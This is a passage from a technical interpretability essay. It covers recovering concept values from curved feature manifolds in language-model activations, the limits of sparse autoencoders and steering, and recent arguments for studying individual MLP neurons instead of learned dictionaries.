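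Now take a closed curve that fills six dimensions, made of three harmonics of equal strength:

a(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)/√3.

This has the same number of dimensions as Claude's character-count curve, though that curve is open and less regular. Each value has two unknowns, its position and its weight, and the activation has six numbers, so no method can recover more than three values in general.

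Three positive values can in fact be recovered at any three distinct positions. The certificate from the case of positive weights needs only a small change. Let

q(θ) = 1 − C · sin²((θ − θ₁)/2) · sin²((θ − θ₂)/2) · sin²((θ − θ₃)/2),

and choose C so that q averages to zero around the circle, since this curve has no constant term. Then q contains only the first three harmonics, equals 1 at the three values and is smaller everywhere else. It may fall below −1, which does no harm when negative weights are not allowed. Minimizing the total weight therefore returns the three values exactly, if there is no noise.

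This no longer holds with a fourth value, because four values with equal weight, 90 degrees apart, add up to zero, and the activation is the same as if the concept were absent. If weights can be negative, it can fail with only two values, because 0° and 180° with weight 1 give the same vector as 90° and 270° with weight −1.

Noise reduces the number of values that can be resolved to well below three. Two values 30 degrees apart, each with weight 1, add up to a vector of length 1.71, and the best single value reproduces all of it except a remainder of length 0.21. The classifiers in the character-count study had a root-mean-square error of five characters. If 150 counts were spread evenly around this curve, that error would be 12 degrees, which corresponds to noise of about 0.45 in each direction, too much to detect the remainder. The remainder would reach twice the noise only when the two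 values were about 70 degrees apart, or 29 characters. At this noise level, I would expect to resolve at most two values, and only if they are far apart.

The separation theorems don't help with a curve like this. Its highest harmonic is 3, so f_c is 3. A separation of 2/f_c would be two thirds of the circle, but no two points on a circle are more than half of it apart. The weaker condition, 1.26/f_c, is 151 degrees, which allows at most two values. The proofs also require f_c to be at least 128 for the first condition and 1,000 for the second. A curve with that many harmonics and a constant term spans 257 or 2,001 dimensions, and GPT-2's activations have fewer than 2,001.

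### What the length of a vector means

In signal processing, the weight c_k is a physical amplitude that can take any value. In a network, it is less clear whether a vector's length means anything. Gurnee and colleagues read the character count from the nearest point on the curve and treat the length of the projection as the model's confidence. The set of possible vectors is then a surface that contains the curve at every scale, down to the origin. In Bhalla and colleagues' model, each concept contributes a point on its manifold with no separate weight, so a circle has a fixed radius.

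Some mixtures would be readable if every hour had a fixed length. Suppose that length is 1 and the activation contains two hours. Their sum points midway between them and has length 2cos(δ/2), where δ is the angle between them, so we can solve for both hours. But this only works if we know there are two. The sum of 5:00 and 13:00 has length 1 and points at 9:00, just like 9:00 alone.

If a vector's length represents confidence, even the number of values it encodes is ambiguous. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a flat circle of radius 1. Half of Monday plus half of Wednesday then gives a vector that points to Tuesday and has length 0.62, which an observer would read as Tuesday alone, with low confidence.

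Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions whether lengths and sums have stable meanings. The note describes a direction, found by gradient descent, that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different lengths. In a second experiment, two vectors each steer towards a different task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

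These vectors were optimized to behave this way, so they don't show that the network's own features behave the same way. Hewitt replies that averages of activations and SAE directions are no more natural than these vectors, and acknowledges that some directions may still behave linearly. I think the experiments are more relevant to editing activations than to decomposing them. An activation can be a sum of points on curves while later layers respond to that sum very nonlinearly. In that case, recovering the right θ and weight would not be enough to predict the effect of changing them.

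### An encoder replaces the solver

The BLASSO's guarantees apply to its exact minimizer, but an SAE or a block-sparse featurizer computes its code in one linear step, followed by a threshold or a selection rule. Shi and colleagues stress that recovery guarantees depend on the class of decoder. In theoretical models, the width needed for a single linear map to recover every combination of active features grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. With sparse optimization, the width can grow in proportion to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

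Because it uses thresholding, a trained encoder falls somewhere between these two and can miss features that a solver would find in the same activation. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorem on capture by taking the dictionary from the trained SAE but computing the coefficients with orthogonal matching pursuit. This separates the quality of the dictionary from that of the encoder, but it also means that the theorem does not apply to the coefficients the SAE itself produces.

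Given a library of learned curves, sliding Frank–Wolfe could likewise search for the concept and the value of θ that best match the unexplained part of an activation, add that atom and refit. It would stop once no value of any known concept could improve the objective further. The user would have to run this for every token and choose λ without an independent measure of the noise, because the unexplained part consists largely of features missing from the library.

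Good scores can't replace such a check. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Even an exact check would only show that the decomposition is optimal for that library, and the library may still contain the wrong curves.

### Is it worth writing the curve down?

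Discrete features often approximate a curve well enough, as Claude's ten character-count features do. On a flat circle, combinations of two neighbouring directions reproduce the arc between them exactly, because the two directions span the plane. On the three-harmonic curve, the best combination of two neighbours misses 3.5% of the squared length at the midpoint between them when there are ten evenly spaced directions, and 0.2% when there are twenty.

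Finding the curve also takes a lot of researcher time, according to Gurnee and colleagues, and becomes difficult for concepts that are hard to parametrize. Their first attempt to understand line breaking, using only classifiers and interventions, went badly. They fitted one-dimensional regressions and looked for a quantity that conflated position in the line with line width. They found the right quantities only after the discrete features had pointed to them. So the argument for curves is weaker for discovery than for describing something already found.

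A flat subspace may be enough for other purposes. In the same study, it was the most convenient description for interventions, because one can remove or replace a component without knowing any θ. The block-sparse featurizers also recovered most of each known shape using only subspaces.

On the other hand, a curve can replace many features and many more interactions between them. If ten features represent the character count and another ten the line width, an attention head that compares the two involves 100 pairs of features. In terms of curves, the head rotates one curve to line it up with the other. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra detail in the discrete description a complexity tax. They add that other kinds of structure, such as hierarchies of features, might reduce it too.

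Curves also matter for steering, because a straight path between two points on a curve normally leaves the curve. On a circle of radius 1, the path between two points 90 degrees apart comes within 0.71 of the centre, and the path between opposite points passes through it. Strengthening a single SAE direction similarly moves activations off the curve if that direction covers only a small part of it. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as one explanation for why such steering is often brittle.

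However, this doesn't require a formula for the curve. In their steering experiments, Bhalla and colleagues divided each concept's range into 5 to 10 bins and moved in straight lines between the average activations of neighbouring bins. With ten equal bins on a circle and values spread evenly within them, this path is never more than 7% of the radius from the circle. This method requires knowing the order of the bins, which a list of SAE directions doesn't provide.

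A subspace would not be enough to detect unusual activations. A block fits every vector in its subspace equally well, so it cannot be used to flag a vector there that matches no value of the concept. With an explicit curve, one can subtract the best-fitting single value and measure what remains. For an equal mix of two values 60 degrees apart on the three-harmonic curve, the remainder is 61% of the vector's length, whereas a six-dimensional block leaves no remainder. The check would be useless on a flat circle, where every direction corresponds to some value, and much less sensitive with realistic noise. So far, the argument is based only on geometry and has not been tested in a trained network.

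### Should activations be decomposed at all?

In late 2026, several researchers proposed studying a network's own neurons, the hidden units of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, instead of learning directions, blocks or curves. Each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed output vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream, the running sum that later layers take as input. Most work on SAEs and curves decomposes the residual stream.

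Researchers had largely given up on single neurons because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, which the standard explanation attributed to superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1 and that people can study networks directly. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and, from preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main job.

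Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these MLPs to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether they would fire on a passage, as opposed to random text. Tigges and colleagues say that if single neurons had lacked an identifiable role, the meaningful units might have been groups of neurons, or directions and manifolds in activation space.

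Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, reach a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

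Neurons need no extra training, a practical advantage over every featurizer discussed so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

It is less clear whether neurons give a short description. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, intact in the model they tested. Counting it raises the share of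 neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%.

Both views could be right about different parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. This expectation is based more on reasoning than on measurement. If it is correct, researchers would still need to decompose the residual stream, where they found the curves for days, colours and character counts.

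A neuron with a clear function can also be a tile, covering only part of a continuous feature. Each curve detector in InceptionV1 responds to a narrow range of orientations, so each has a concise and accurate description, but someone still has to put them together to see that the network represents orientation as a continuous quantity. Studying neurons therefore avoids the instability of learned dictionaries but still splits a continuous concept into pieces.

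An analysis of MLP neurons alone would miss most of the mechanism behind Claude's character count. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads affect this representation four times as much as the MLPs do. In the first layer, the output of each important head seems to lie along a single line, and the curve appears only in their sum.
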